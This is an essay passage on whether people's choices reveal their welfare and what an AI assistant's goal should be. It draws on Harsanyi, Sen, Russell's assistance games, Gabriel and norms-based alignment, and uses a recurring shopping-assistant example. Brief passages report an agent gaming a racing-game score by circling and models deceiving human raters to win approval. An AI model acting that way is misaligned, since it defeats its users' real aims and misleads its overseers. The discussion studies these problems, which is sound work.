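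Harsanyi's later paper, *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, uses the term "informed preferences" and illustrates it with several cases. Ron has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he wrongly believes that it works better than A. His informed preference is for A. A drug addict may decide after careful reflection that she would be better off without the drug, and seek medical help, but still give in to the urge. Harsanyi takes quitting to be her informed preference, though if she decided just as carefully to continue, he would accept that too. He cites Freud, who refused strong painkillers in his last illness because he would rather be in pain than unable to think clearly. Harsanyi also excludes what he calls spurious preferences, such as a neurotic's compulsion to wash his hands, or a taste that someone fakes because it is fashionable and eventually believes is his own.

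Informed preferences are hypothetical, and Harsanyi acknowledges that nobody can observe them directly. So even though this theory defines welfare by preference, the choices people make are only evidence of it. Critiques such as *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* object to the psychology behind this kind of correction and question whether a consistent set of preferences lies beneath people's mistakes.

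Hausman (2012), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, rejects the stronger claim even for preferences that are "informed, rational, and generally spruced up". In one of Hersch's examples, a woman drinks water that she knows contains arsenic, because this is the only way to convince the authorities that arsenic is in the water supply of millions of people. She has made no factual error, so if welfare consists in satisfying informed preferences, drinking the water is good for her, though it kills her. Harsanyi can't answer that she must be seeking her own happiness, because he argues that altruism is real and that parents make sacrifices mainly for their children's sake.

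A defender could count only informed preferences about the person's own life, but would then need a way to identify them. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* answers five objections to such theories, including the doubt about reconstructing people's preferences, but defends only specific versions of the theories.

Harsanyi also left sadism, envy, resentment and malice out of the total that society should promote, even when they are among a person's true preferences. He excluded them on moral grounds, rather than as errors, because goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help him hurt another. A designer who followed Harsanyi would therefore need both a method of finding out what users truly prefer and a rule about which of those preferences an assistant should serve.

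### When choices and interests diverge

Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, list five conditions under which revealed preferences are likely to differ from "normative preferences", the preferences that represent a person's actual interests. The evidence comes mostly from saving and borrowing, but each condition has a counterpart in shopping.

| Condition | Evidence | Case for a shopping assistant |
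|---|---|---|
| Passive choice | At four firms, 25–43% of employees were in the savings plan six months after joining the firm if they had to opt in, and 86–96% if enrolment was automatic | Ruth never cancels a subscription |
| Complexity | Participation in savings plans was 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower for every ten extra funds on offer | She gives up comparing sixty kettles and takes the first |
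| Limited experience | New credit-card holders paid four times as much in fees as experienced ones | She buys her first mattress |
| Marketing by third parties | Fees for funds tracking the same share index varied by a factor of about ten | She pays more for an advertised brand of the same salt |
| Choices over time | People discount delays more steeply in the short run than in the long run | She plans to cook on Friday, then orders a takeaway |

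Beshears and colleagues illustrate the last condition with a simple calculation. Suppose an effort costs 4 units of utility and brings a benefit of 6 one period later, and that a person gives everything in the future half the weight of the present. When she plans ahead, both figures are in the future, so the effort looks worthwhile. When the time comes, the cost is immediate and keeps its full weight:

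$$\text{in advance: } -\tfrac12(4)+\tfrac12(6)=1 \qquad\qquad \text{at the time: } -4+\tfrac12(6)=-1$$

She will plan to make the effort and then not make it. Her choices show two opposed preferences, and deciding which one represents her interests requires further assumptions.

The paper offers six partial remedies. An economist can build a model that includes people's biases, then state which of the estimated preferences should count. She can make people choose by a deadline, with no default. She can give more weight to choices made after long experience, or average the choices of many people if their errors are likely to cancel out, though this hides real differences between them. She can rely more on experts and on people with substantial training. Or she can ask people what they want. At one company, two-thirds of the employees surveyed said they were saving too little. A third of those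 planned to save more within two months, but almost none did.

Beshears and colleagues would let governments and employers give advice when these measures tend to agree, provided that people can ignore it. When the measures conflict, they would leave people alone. A shopping assistant could follow this rule by suggesting a different tea only if Ruth's sleep, her own complaints and her choices after learning about the caffeine all indicated that she would be better off switching. This partly answers Hersch, because the assistant doesn't need to know which measure is best when they agree. But leaving Ruth alone is not neutral if the assistant reorders the tea automatically, so it would have to stop and ask her.

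### Assistance games

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed three principles for building beneficial machines. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. Russell treats behaviour as evidence of preferences, not as their definition. By preferences he means everything that a person might care about, which includes both Ruth's own comfort and her hopes for her nephew. His target is therefore closer to Hausman's all-inclusive ranking than to welfare.

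The assistance game puts these ideas into mathematical form. Alan Fern and colleagues introduced it in 2014 under another name, and in 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and others called their version cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define it as a game in which a human and an assistant act in the same environment and share one reward function. The reward depends on a parameter θ, which at first only the human knows. At each step t, the human takes an action $a_t^H$ and the assistant an action $a_t^R$ in the current state $s_t$. Together they try to maximise

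$$J=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{\,t-1}R(s_t,a_t^H,a_t^R;\theta)\right]$$

The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. The assistant never sees θ, so it must infer θ from what the human does, using a model of how people with different values of θ behave. The assistant can act while it learns, unlike an observer in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, and its actions can draw out information.

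Suppose the assistant assigns a 60% probability to a coat being worth 10 to Ruth and a 40% probability to its being worth −10. Buying the coat at once has an expected value of 2. If the assistant asks first, and Ruth says yes only when the coat is worth having, the expected value is 6, or 5 after subtracting 1 for the inconvenience of answering. An assistant that was certain of the coat's value would gain nothing by asking. Russell and his colleagues used similar reasoning to argue that an uncertain machine has a reason to let people switch it off. But the advantage of asking depends on Ruth's judgement. If she gives the wrong answer 40% of the time, the expected value of asking falls to 2, or 1 after subtracting the inconvenience, and the assistant does better to buy the coat without asking her.

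Uncertainty therefore protects against acting confidently on a wrong guess. Laidlaw and colleagues claim that assistance games have a further advantage over reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model can score highly by deceiving the person who rates it. In an assistance game, the model's success depends on the hidden reward itself, so it gains nothing by winning approval through deception.

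None of this determines what θ stands for. Laidlaw and colleagues allow it to represent any information that encodes the shared goal, so a designer could use it for what Ruth wants, what she would want if informed, or what is good for her. Suppose it represents her welfare, and she orders chocolate at midnight. The assistant starts with even odds that the chocolate is good for her. If it assumes that she orders 90% of the time when it is good for her and 10% of the time when it isn't, the order raises the probability to 90%. If it assumes that late at night she orders 90% of the time when it is good for her and 80% when it isn't, the probability rises only to about 53%. If θ is what she wants at that moment, the order may be all the evidence the assistant needs. Asking her "Are you sure?" won't tell the designer which of these models to use. *The Specification Trap* (2025) adds that an assistant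 uncertain about which utility function a person has still assumes that she has one.

For years, researchers could solve only very small assistance games, with around ten or fewer possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one in Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals. The human sees the plan of a house, and the assistant must infer it by watching her build. A standard learning algorithm, PPO, gave almost no help, because early in training most of its guesses lowered the reward and it learned to build next to nothing. The new method, AssistanceZero, trains a network to predict the human's actions and the rewards, then uses those predictions to search for good moves. In tests with a simulated human, AssistanceZero cut the human's building actions from 200 to 158 and raised the completed share of the house from about 71% to 80%. It also reduced the number of actions that real players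 needed, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. In one case, it built the walls too high, and after the player removed one block, it removed the other extra ones.

The experiment shows that the method can work on a large problem, but success meant building the house as planned, so nobody had to ask whether the house was good for the player. For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues only sketch how assistance games might replace training on human feedback.

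Two theoretical papers from 2026 address the difficulty of computing good strategies. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify a class of games in which the human can reveal her goal in a single step, by choosing an action from which the assistant can learn more than it would from other equally useful actions. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for both players to learn over repeated rounds. Its guarantee on their total reward is relative to a fixed fraction of what the best joint strategy would have earned.

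*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the human already chooses well. It considers people who are still finding out what they like, such as a viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. If the observer can assume only that a person's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero, it can learn which option is best for her, as measured by her own reward. No method can guarantee that it will also learn how much better that option is than the others, since she may stop trying them. An assistant that has watched Ruth settle on thrillers may therefore know what to offer her, but not how much she would lose if they were unavailable. If a person's choices instead settle into the Boltzmann pattern, with a known rationality parameter and a fixed total for the rewards, the observer can recover the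 reward of every option from how often she picks each one.

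## The view that AI should aim at well-being, values or norms instead

In an assistance game, the designer still has to decide what the hidden reward represents. Some philosophers and AI researchers think it should not represent preferences, even corrected ones. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) compares six possible targets, mainly for the case of one person with one AI agent. To see how they differ, suppose Ruth tells her shopping assistant to buy as much coffee as it can for £20.

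| Target | What the agent does | With Ruth's coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What she tells it to do | Buys the largest quantity, however stale |
| Expressed intentions | What she means it to do | Buys as much as she can drink while it is fresh |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour shows she prefers | Buys the strong roast she usually orders |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if rational and informed | Buys decaffeinated, if she would want that once she knew why she sleeps badly |
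| Interests or well-being | What is objectively best for her | Buys less coffee, if that is better for her |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines this | Avoids a cheap supplier that uses forced labour |

Following instructions literally can defeat their purpose. Gabriel describes an agent that learned to maximise its score in a racing game by going round in circles instead of finishing the race. An agent that understood what Ruth meant would avoid such mistakes, but it would also carry out a foolish or harmful plan if that was what she meant.

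Revealed preferences are practical because the agent can observe them and act on them when Ruth has given no instructions. However, her everyday choices show little about what she would want in an emergency. Gabriel also has three objections of principle. First, people prefer things that harm them, because of ignorance, addiction, a strong preference for immediate rewards or a wish to hurt themselves. Second, they have preferences about how other people behave, even in private, and some of these are malicious. Third, people who have had few opportunities may come to want little, so a system that follows their choices can entrench the unfairness they have suffered.

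Better information might correct a choice that harms Ruth. But a neighbour who disapproves of her love life may know all the facts and be happier if she gives it up, so his preference may correctly reflect his welfare. The reason not to help him is that Ruth has a claim to run her own life, and measuring his welfare more accurately would not reveal that claim.

Informed preferences don't solve this problem because they can include malice, as Harsanyi accepted. Some philosophers reply that rationality rules out worthless ends, such as spending one's life counting blades of grass, but they disagree about which ends it requires. Gabriel finds more agreement about interests. Most people accept that health, security, education, autonomy and relationships make a life go better. But stealing might be in Ruth's interest. Facts about interests also don't determine how to weigh hers against other people's,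 or whether animals and future generations count.

He therefore favours values, which can combine the other targets. For example, an agent could follow Ruth's intentions unless that would harm someone else. He warns that the usual training methods may not suit every set of values. Reinforcement learning maximises a total, so it fits the utilitarian aim of creating the most happiness better than it fits rights, which forbid some acts even when they would raise the total.

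Gabriel also points out that designers can only align a system with people's beliefs about value, and those beliefs conflict. So he looks for a fair way to select principles that people with different moral views could endorse on reflection. Their endorsement would give the principles authority, so the role of choice would be to justify principles rather than to reveal or define anyone's welfare.

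### Flourishing and paternalism

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should aim at well-being directly. They compare current safety research to a psychology that studies only mental illness. A system can avoid dangerous outputs and still flatter its users or waste their time. In their account, flourishing includes health, life satisfaction, meaning, character and close relationships, and its ingredients vary between people and cultures. A television assistant with this target would need to know whether Ruth sleeps well and sees her friends, but her viewing record contains little about either.

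The hardest objection to this target is that it invites paternalism, meaning interference with a person's choices for her own good. The objection is weak when Ruth has made a mistake she would want pointed out, and strongest when she has made none. Suppose she knows that staying up will leave her tired but thinks an evening with her brother is worth it, and an assistant that gives great weight to sleep stops the series at eleven. Its designers may have underrated the evening, but even if they haven't, Ruth can reasonably say that the decision was hers.

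Laukkonen and colleagues themselves warn that a system could contain hidden assumptions about the good life, push users towards a narrow set of values and present the pressure as kindness. They answer that users and communities should decide which goals a system pursues. One person might want an assistant that simply follows instructions, while another might ask it to hold her to her long-term aims. The second person has consented to guidance, so nobody is imposing a goal on her.

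This answer still relies on choice. If Ruth asks the assistant in January to stop the series at eleven every night, her request gives it permission to interfere, but doesn't prove that early nights are good for her. Suppose that one night in March she tells it to keep playing. If the assistant always follows her latest instruction, the arrangement fails just when she wanted it to work. But if it follows the January instruction, it overrules an adult who knows what she is doing. Letting her cancel the arrangement only during the day might be a sensible compromise, but it gives her daytime choices more authority than her late-night ones, and Bernheim would ask what justifies that. Permission from a community is an even weaker justification, because Ruth's neighbours might approve a goal that she rejects.

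*Position* (2026), a workshop paper, argues that evolution shaped human values for short-term survival and loyalty to the tribe, so even coherent preferences can lead large, technologically powerful societies into dysfunction. It therefore proposes, as a minimum standard, that AI should be accurate rather than flattering and honest rather than validating. It defends this standard by appealing to people's aspirations, arguing that they would want it when they reflect on the kind of AI they would like to deal with. This appeal makes the standard less of an imposition, but also makes it a kind of corrected preference. If evolution has distorted preferences as deeply as the paper claims, it needs to explain why the preferences people form on reflection are any better.

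### Norms for an assistant's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a target that doesn't require a theory of the good life. They begin with four theses that they call preferentist:

- People behave roughly as if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility function can represent.
- Rational agents maximise expected utility, and designers should hold AI systems to that standard.
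- A system is aligned with one person if it acts to satisfy her preferences as far as possible.
- A system is aligned with many people if it acts to satisfy their combined preferences as far as possible.

A designer could accept some of these and reject others, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think most approaches to alignment assume at least two. One of their arguments against the first is that people make systematic errors that the Boltzmann rule leaves out.

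One argument for treating expected utility as the standard of rationality is that other people can exploit anyone who doesn't follow it. Suppose Ruth can't rank a job in Leeds against a job in Lisbon, but prefers the Leeds job at full pay to the same job at £500 less. She might swap Leeds for Lisbon, then Lisbon for Leeds at the lower pay, and end up £500 worse off. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that she can avoid this by never accepting an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. She has given up Leeds at full pay, so she refuses Leeds at the lower pay. She can therefore rationally leave the two jobs unranked, and an assistant that assumed she had a hidden ranking could be looking for one that doesn't exist.

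Ruth's preferences may also change. She might take up painting and stop caring about promotion without learning any new fact or correcting any error. More information about her old and new preferences won't settle which of them the assistant should serve.

For groups, the main theoretical support for combining preferences is a theorem of Harsanyi's. Suppose that everyone's preferences, and the AI system's, satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, and that everyone has the same beliefs. Suppose also that the system prefers x to y whenever everyone does. Its utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

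$$U(x)=w_1U_1(x)+w_2U_2(x)+\dots+w_nU_n(x)$$

The theorem doesn't supply the weights. Suppose Ruth's utility for the documentary is 2 higher than for the series, and her brother's utility for the series is 4 higher than for the documentary. With equal weights, the series wins. If we multiply all of Ruth's utilities by three, they still describe the same choices, but the documentary wins by 6 to 4. Choices alone don't show which scale to use, so somebody has to decide how to compare Ruth's preferences with her brother's. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that this comparison needs a moral justification that utility theory can't give.

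Instead, they want each system to follow norms that suit its role. A self-driving car should obey the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant. They suggest a good assistant admits uncertainty about what a person wants. When options are hard to compare, it helps her make an informed choice without pretending to know which is best. It also respects her values, lets them develop without manipulating them, and refuses to harm others for her.

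They think that reinforcement learning from human feedback already works partly this way, although its developers describe it as learning preferences. Raters often judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful. A rater who enjoys flattery can still mark a blunt answer as more truthful. Her verdict is evidence about a standard of truthfulness, but little evidence of what she likes or what is good for her. On this interpretation, preferences are still useful as data but are no longer the target.

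Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would base norms that affect many people on agreement. They imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted short stories. Most say yes, so adding up their answers favours building it. But the writers whose stories are copyrighted could reasonably object, and a fair agreement might give them a veto.

The difficulty is settling what the norms are. If people can't agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using norms they would hypothetically accept. But somebody must then predict what people would accept, and under what conditions, which is much like working out their informed preferences. They also say that people who disagree can often use separate systems, as long as these do little harm to others. Where the harm is large, they hope people will at least negotiate minimum safety standards.

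Those who favor norms expect people to agree on them more easily than on a ranking of every possible outcome. That is plausible, but agreement on a principle can hide disagreement about how to apply it. In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, a research brief from the Technical University of Munich that surveys the debate, Li (2026) cites a 2019 review which found that AI ethics guidelines shared many abstract principles but differed significantly in how to carry them out. Li also warns that groups with more resources can dominate the discussions meant to settle norms. An agreement may therefore reflect who had the time and confidence to take part.

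People also make choices when they vote or bargain over a norm, but voting for a norm differs from choosing how to spend one's own evening. Ruth might vote for a rule that assistants must refuse to help anyone spy on a partner, even if she would sometimes like to break it. Her vote expresses a judgement about how assistants should behave, and the rule may be a good one even if it does nothing for her welfare. So role norms don't replace a theory of welfare, because an assistant could fully respect Ruth's autonomy while she made herself miserable.

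### Thick models of value

An assistant that follows the norms of its role must still understand what Ruth cares about. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, argue that preference rankings leave out people's reasons, such as whether someone puts her career before her friends out of ambition or because of social pressure. They also argue that a ranking can't convey the social meaning of a bow or of applause. Plain text can include reasons but leaves too much open. For example, the instruction "be helpful" doesn't settle whether an assistant should give a student the answers to a take-home exam.

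They propose thick models of value. Philosophers call a word such as "honest" or "cruel" thick because it describes as well as evaluates, whereas "good" describes very little. A thick model records what a person pays attention to when she makes a meaningful choice, in what situation, why it matters to her and how it relates to her other values. It also has rules for what can count as a value, much as a grammar has rules for sentences without dictating what anyone should say. One possible rule excludes aims that are only means to something else, such as acquiring wealth. Other possible rules require a value to connect with real practices, or to have proved useful from many people's points of view.

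A thick model can also treat some changes of value as improvements. Suppose Ruth values both honesty and tact, and they conflict when a friend asks about his novel, which she thinks is bad. She may come to see both as parts of respecting the person she is talking to, and this wider value helps her decide when to be blunt.

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) presents the most developed method for collecting such values. It defines values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. If you are picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend, wanting a place that allows an intimate conversation reflects something you value, while needing it to be open is only practical.

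In their method, a chatbot interviews people about how an AI should respond to a difficult request and writes a "values card" recording what matters to each person. One request comes from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. A participant might begin with a slogan or a verdict and end with a card about helping the girl find people with more life experience to talk to. Participants then say which of two cards is wiser for that situation, and their answers form a network called a moral graph.

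The result can differ from a vote on people's original values. Suppose 60 people start with card A and 40 with card B, but 45 of the first group come to think B wiser and nobody in the second group switches. On a simple count, B now wins by 85 to 15. Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three divisive requests. About 89% felt that the process represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value wasn't judged the wisest. On abortion, values from women who had sought advice about it often ranked near the top, although nobody had labelled them experts.

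Edelman and colleagues also give the example of a user interested in "healthy living". Suppose Ruth tells her assistant that she wants to be healthier. A system that treats health as a number to maximise might set her a daily step count. An assistant with a thick model asks what she means, and she describes a holiday when she swam every morning with a friend and felt lively all day. The assistant drafts an entry about looking for exercise that leaves her lively, and she adds that the company matters as much as the swimming. It then suggests a Saturday swim with the friend instead of an hour alone on a treadmill. When the pool closes for repairs, a system using only her past choices would suggest another pool, but an assistant using the entry could also suggest a dance class with the same friend. If the suggestion is wrong, Ruth can read the entry and correct it.

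Little of this is working technology yet. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations, and Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model on a moral graph to future work. Edelman and colleagues also list as an open question whether values collected in this way can reliably guide an AI agent's behaviour.

Ruth's account of herself may also be a rationalisation. Perhaps she swam only because her friend insisted, and now describes the holiday in a way that fits the sort of person she would like to be. Li treats the long-known gap between what people say and what they do mainly as a reason to doubt that behaviour shows their values, since circumstances may stop them from acting on those values. But the gap is equally a reason to doubt what they say.

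Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, prefer stated principles to observed behaviour because, they argue, people are better at defining rational principles than at following them. They cite a study in which the preferences people showed in conversations with language models differed from those they had stated in a survey, but this difference doesn't show which preferences were right. Ruth could also be good at stating rules of consistent choice without being good at knowing why she went swimming.

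Rodemann and colleagues also point out that some biases don't shrink as the sample grows, including people's tendency to agree with what is suggested to them. This is a problem for the moral graph because the chatbot helps put people's values into words before they approve them. Edelman and colleagues similarly argue that plain-text methods make it hard to separate what users think from suggestions they merely accept. The moral graph's high approval figures can't rule out that people merely accepted the chatbot's suggestions. A better test would be to ask people weeks later, without the chatbot, to explain what mattered to them, and compare their answers with the cards and with what they had done in the meantime.

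Picking the wiser of two cards is itself a choice, in the same format as a rater's choice between two answers. If "wiser" means the card that participants pick, the method defines wisdom by choice, and they can't be wrong about it. If their picks are only evidence of which value is wiser, they can all be wrong, and we need another reason to trust them. Edelman and colleagues offer one when they say that a better value corrects an omission or reconciles two conflicting values. A critic could use that standard to challenge the winning card, even if almost everyone had voted for it.

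## Do people choose only what is good for them?

Someone who picks the wiser of two values cards isn't trying to make her own life go better, and neither is Ruth when she puts on the crime series for her brother. An assistant that infers a person's welfare from her choices will go wrong unless such cases are rare or what she does for others also benefits her. Sen thought neither condition could be assumed, and he distinguished three motives to show why.

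A person acts from self-interest when she aims at her own welfare, and that welfare depends only on what she herself enjoys. She has sympathy when her concern for other people affects how well off she is. She acts from commitment when she acts for some reason other than her own welfare, as with Jill's promise to stay sober. In Sen's example, someone who feels ill on learning that prisoners are being tortured has sympathy for them. Someone who feels no worse, but believes that torture is wrong and is prepared to act against it, has a commitment.

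Sen called action from sympathy egoistic. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, points out that sympathy can be just a feeling, as when Ruth is glad that her brother has found a job she did nothing to get him. But when she acts from sympathy, she helps him because his pleasure will please her, and she wouldn't do it otherwise. Her welfare includes her gladness about her brother, so in helping him she is still choosing for the sake of her own welfare.

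People who act from commitment may choose something other than what is best for them. Sen first defined commitment as choosing something that one believes will leave one worse off than another available option would. He then widened the definition to include choices that happen to be best for the chooser, as long as that isn't why she makes them. Suppose Ruth spends Saturday helping her brother move house, and expects to enjoy it more than anything else she could do that day. She is acting from commitment if she would still have gone expecting to be miserable, because then enjoyment isn't her reason for going. Peacock concludes that a committed choice can be anything from the best to the worst available option for the chooser's expected welfare, because it is the reason for a choice that makes it committed.

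This is what Sen meant when he wrote that commitment "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare". A record of Ruth's Saturdays shows that she went, but not whether she would still have gone if she had expected a worse day. *Amartya Sen's commitments* quotes him as saying that evidence about how much commitment matters must come from introspection and discussion as well as from observing choices.

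He also proposed that people rank their own preference rankings. For example, someone who likes lamb more than lentils may wish she preferred lentils, and order them for that reason. A restaurant app that inferred her tastes from that order would be wrong about which dish she enjoys more, but it would probably predict her next order correctly.

### Can a person act on someone else's goals?

Sen later went further, holding that a committed person's choices need not even reflect her own goals (Peter and Schmid, 2005, *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*). The philosopher Philip Pettit objects that this is hard to make sense of. Suppose Ruth's brother asks her to turn the television down so that he can bid for a model railway over the phone. She thinks the railway is a waste of money, but she turns the sound down. Sen could say that she is acting on her brother's goal and not on her own.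 But if she turns it down so that he can bid, then she is trying to let him bid, and it's natural to call that her goal, even if she adopted it just a moment ago and only because he asked.

Pettit thinks rational choice theory can accommodate commitment once it distinguishes "phenomenal" desires (roughly, those a person feels) from "non-phenomenal" ones. Ruth may feel no wish for the railway bid to go ahead and still have a non-phenomenal desire to let him make it. Schmid defends Sen by pointing to goals that people have together. When Ruth and her brother carry a sofa downstairs, getting it down is their goal, and it isn't obvious that each of them must also have a private one.

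Pettit seems to be right about Ruth and the television, but his objection doesn't restore the link between choice and welfare. Even if letting her brother bid has become her goal, she may not benefit when he succeeds.

Hausman replies to Sen by treating commitment as one of the things that shape a preference, which he takes to be a ranking that reflects every motive. If Ruth gives up her Saturday out of duty, then she prefers to give it up, all things considered. Economists can keep their theory of choice, because a person with true beliefs still chooses what she most prefers. But since the ranking now includes Ruth's duties, a high rank no longer shows that an option is good for her. An economist could leave her duties out to get a ranking closer to her welfare, but that ranking would fail to predict where she spends her Saturday. Hausman accepts that the ranking that predicts her choices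 doesn't measure her welfare, since he never thought that welfare was preference satisfaction. A designer who wants one reward function to do both can't accept this so easily.

### Self-sacrifice and the stranger on the train

Philosophers have met the same difficulty in desire theories of well-being. In *Self-Interest and the Concept of Self-Sacrifice*, Overvold (1980) considered the view that a person's self-interest lies in whatever she most wants to do, all things considered. On this view, any voluntary and informed act is in her self-interest, because it is what she most wants to do. But an act of self-sacrifice must be voluntary and informed, since otherwise she is the victim of force or of a mistake, and it must also be against her self-interest. Self-sacrifice would therefore be impossible if the view were true.

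Correcting preferences that rest on false beliefs doesn't avoid this bad result, because the woman in Hersch's example knew she was drinking arsenic.

Chris Heathwood, a philosopher who defends desire theories, replies that a theory that counts every desire can still allow for self-sacrifice if it adds up satisfied desires over a whole life. Suppose Ruth turns down a job in Lisbon to look after her mother. Today, her desire to stay has a strength of 10 and her desire to go has a strength of 8, so she stays. But in each of the next five years, she will also have desires worth 4 that only going would have satisfied. Over her life, she gets 10 by staying and would have got 28 by going, so she is worse off on this theory even though she did what she most wanted to do at the time.

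This answers Overvold's charge of impossibility, but it doesn't deal with a person who never stops caring most about somebody else. If Ruth wants above all, in every one of those years, for her mother to be comfortable, and her mother is comfortable, then under the theory Ruth has had five years of satisfied desire, however exhausted and lonely she has been.

In Derek Parfit's best-known case, nobody makes a sacrifice or even a choice. A traveller on a train meets a stranger who has a serious illness. He feels for her and strongly wants her to be cured. They part, and he forgets her. Much later she recovers, but he never hears of it. If welfare is simply the satisfaction of one's desires, her recovery makes his life go better. Parfit found that hard to believe, as do most people. On Peacock's reading of Sen, a person gains through sympathy only by knowing that someone else is better off,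 so the traveller doesn't gain from her recovery in that way.

One repair is to count only desires about the person's own life. Overvold's version, as Brandt describes it in *Overvold on Self-Interest and Self-Sacrifice*, counts a desire only if the person must be alive when it is satisfied. The stranger can recover whether or not the traveller is alive, so the traveller's desire no longer counts. Neither does Ruth's desire for her mother to be comfortable.

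But suppose Ruth wants to be the one who looks after her mother. She has to be alive to do that, so the desire counts, and the theory again implies that the exhausting years were good for her. Overvold's restriction also excludes some desires that seem to matter to a person's welfare. A football supporter's team could win without her, so her desire for a win doesn't count. But if she has looked forward to the match all week and watches them win, her Saturday has surely gone better for it. Brandt found the restriction counterintuitive and rejected the desire theory altogether. Even someone who likes the restriction can't apply it to a list of purchases. If Ruth pays for her nephew's swimming lessons, the receipt doesn't show whether she wants him to be able to swim or wants to be a good aunt.

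Heathwood's other repair uses a distinction much like Fanciullo's between behavioural and genuine preference. Wanting something can mean being disposed to bring it about, or being attracted to it. If only attraction counts towards welfare, self-sacrifice is easy to explain. The woman was disposed to drink the arsenic, but nothing about drinking it attracted her. The football supporter's desire still counts, as it should, because a desire doesn't have to be about the person's own life to count.

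This repair is better, but it still has trouble with the case of the stranger on the train. The traveller may have been strongly attracted to the idea of her recovery. To exclude his case, a desire theorist has to add a condition, for instance that he must still have the desire when she recovers, or that he must know she has recovered. The repair may also leave out some real benefits. Someone who finishes a long translation out of stubbornness, without ever being attracted to the prospect of finishing, may still have gained something by it.

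A system that learns from behaviour faces the difficulty Fanciullo raised, that people often act against what attracts them. Heathwood's proposal may save the desire theory, but it does not support the claim that choice defines welfare.

### What people would choose and what would make them happier

How often choice and welfare diverge is partly an empirical question. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) presented hypothetical choices to 2,699 people: 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a representative sample of 1,000 American adults, and 633 Cornell University students. One choice was between a job paying $80,000 that allowed seven and a half hours of sleep a night and a job paying $140,000 that allowed six. Respondents said which option they thought they would choose and which they thought would make them happier, or more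 satisfied with life. Most answered both questions. Others answered only one at first, so that neither answer could influence the other.

On average, the option people thought would make them happier was also the one they said they would choose 83% of the time. In Denver, 87% of people gave matching answers when comparing a job that allowed more sleep with one that paid more. Another 12% thought they would be happier with more sleep but would take the money, and only 1% said the reverse. If the mismatches had been careless mistakes, they would probably have been more evenly split.

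| Choice | Happier with the first, would choose the second | Happier with the second, would choose the first |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep or income (Denver) | 12% | 1% |
| Concert or duty (Denver) | 7% | 12% |
| Concert or birthday (Cornell) | 15% | 7% |
| Apple or orange (Cornell) | 3% | 2% |
| Interest or career (Cornell) | 35% | 3% |

The Cornell figures leave out students who expected no difference in happiness. Benjamin and colleagues included the fruit scenario as a check because they could think of little besides enjoyment that would affect that choice, and students' answers about choice and happiness did agree. The widest gap between the two came when students chose between following their interests and taking a more practical career path. In all seven scenarios that set more money against something else, people favoured the money more when they said what they would choose than when they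 said what would make them happier.

Some of the disagreement came from the study's design. The average gap between the proportions favouring an option was 10.8 percentage points when the same people answered both questions, but 7.4 when different people answered each question. Perhaps people who are asked two similar questions in a row assume the answers ought to differ.

To find out what else affected choices, Benjamin and colleagues had the students compare the options on eleven other aspects of life. The students' own happiness was by far the best predictor and accounted for 38% of the variation in their choices. Adding the other aspects raised this to 41%. A one-point rise in expected happiness on a seven-point scale went with a rise of 0.46 on the six-point scale for choice, compared with 0.12 for a sense of purpose, 0.08 each for control over one's life and the happiness of one's family,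 and 0.06 for social status. The other aspects mattered more in the large decisions. In the choice between interest and career, for example, they raised the share of variation explained from 24% to 37%.

When asked about any mismatches in their answers, only 7% of students said they were mistakes, and 23% thought they would regret them. Weakness of will doesn't explain the pattern either. In 28% of cases, people said they would choose one option but would want themselves to choose the other. When Benjamin and colleagues left those cases out, the same factors still helped to predict choices.

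These results count against the idea that people always choose what they expect to make them happiest. The theory of welfare determines whether they also count against the idea that people choose what is good for them. A hedonist can say that a person who chooses an option she expects to make her less happy is choosing against her own good, as she foresees it. On an objective-list theory, a sense of purpose may itself be part of a person's good, so a student who gives up some happiness for it may be choosing well for herself.

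The family result is closer to Sen's point. Among students who expected the same happiness for themselves, those who expected an option to make their families happier were more likely to choose it. Commitment would predict this, but sympathy alone wouldn't, because any pleasure the students took in their families' happiness should already be part of their own. However, the survey measured expectations and hypothetical choices, not reasons, and the Denver responses to the question about duty give reason not to attribute every gap between expected happiness and choice to commitment. More people there chose the concert despite thinking duty would make them happier than chose duty despite thinking the concert would.

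An assistant that assumed people choose whatever will make them happiest would have been right about five times in six on these questions. It would do very well on choices of fruit but much worse on choices of career. Its errors about careers would tend to favour money and the practical option, so collecting more choices wouldn't make them cancel out.

### Counting one person's good twice

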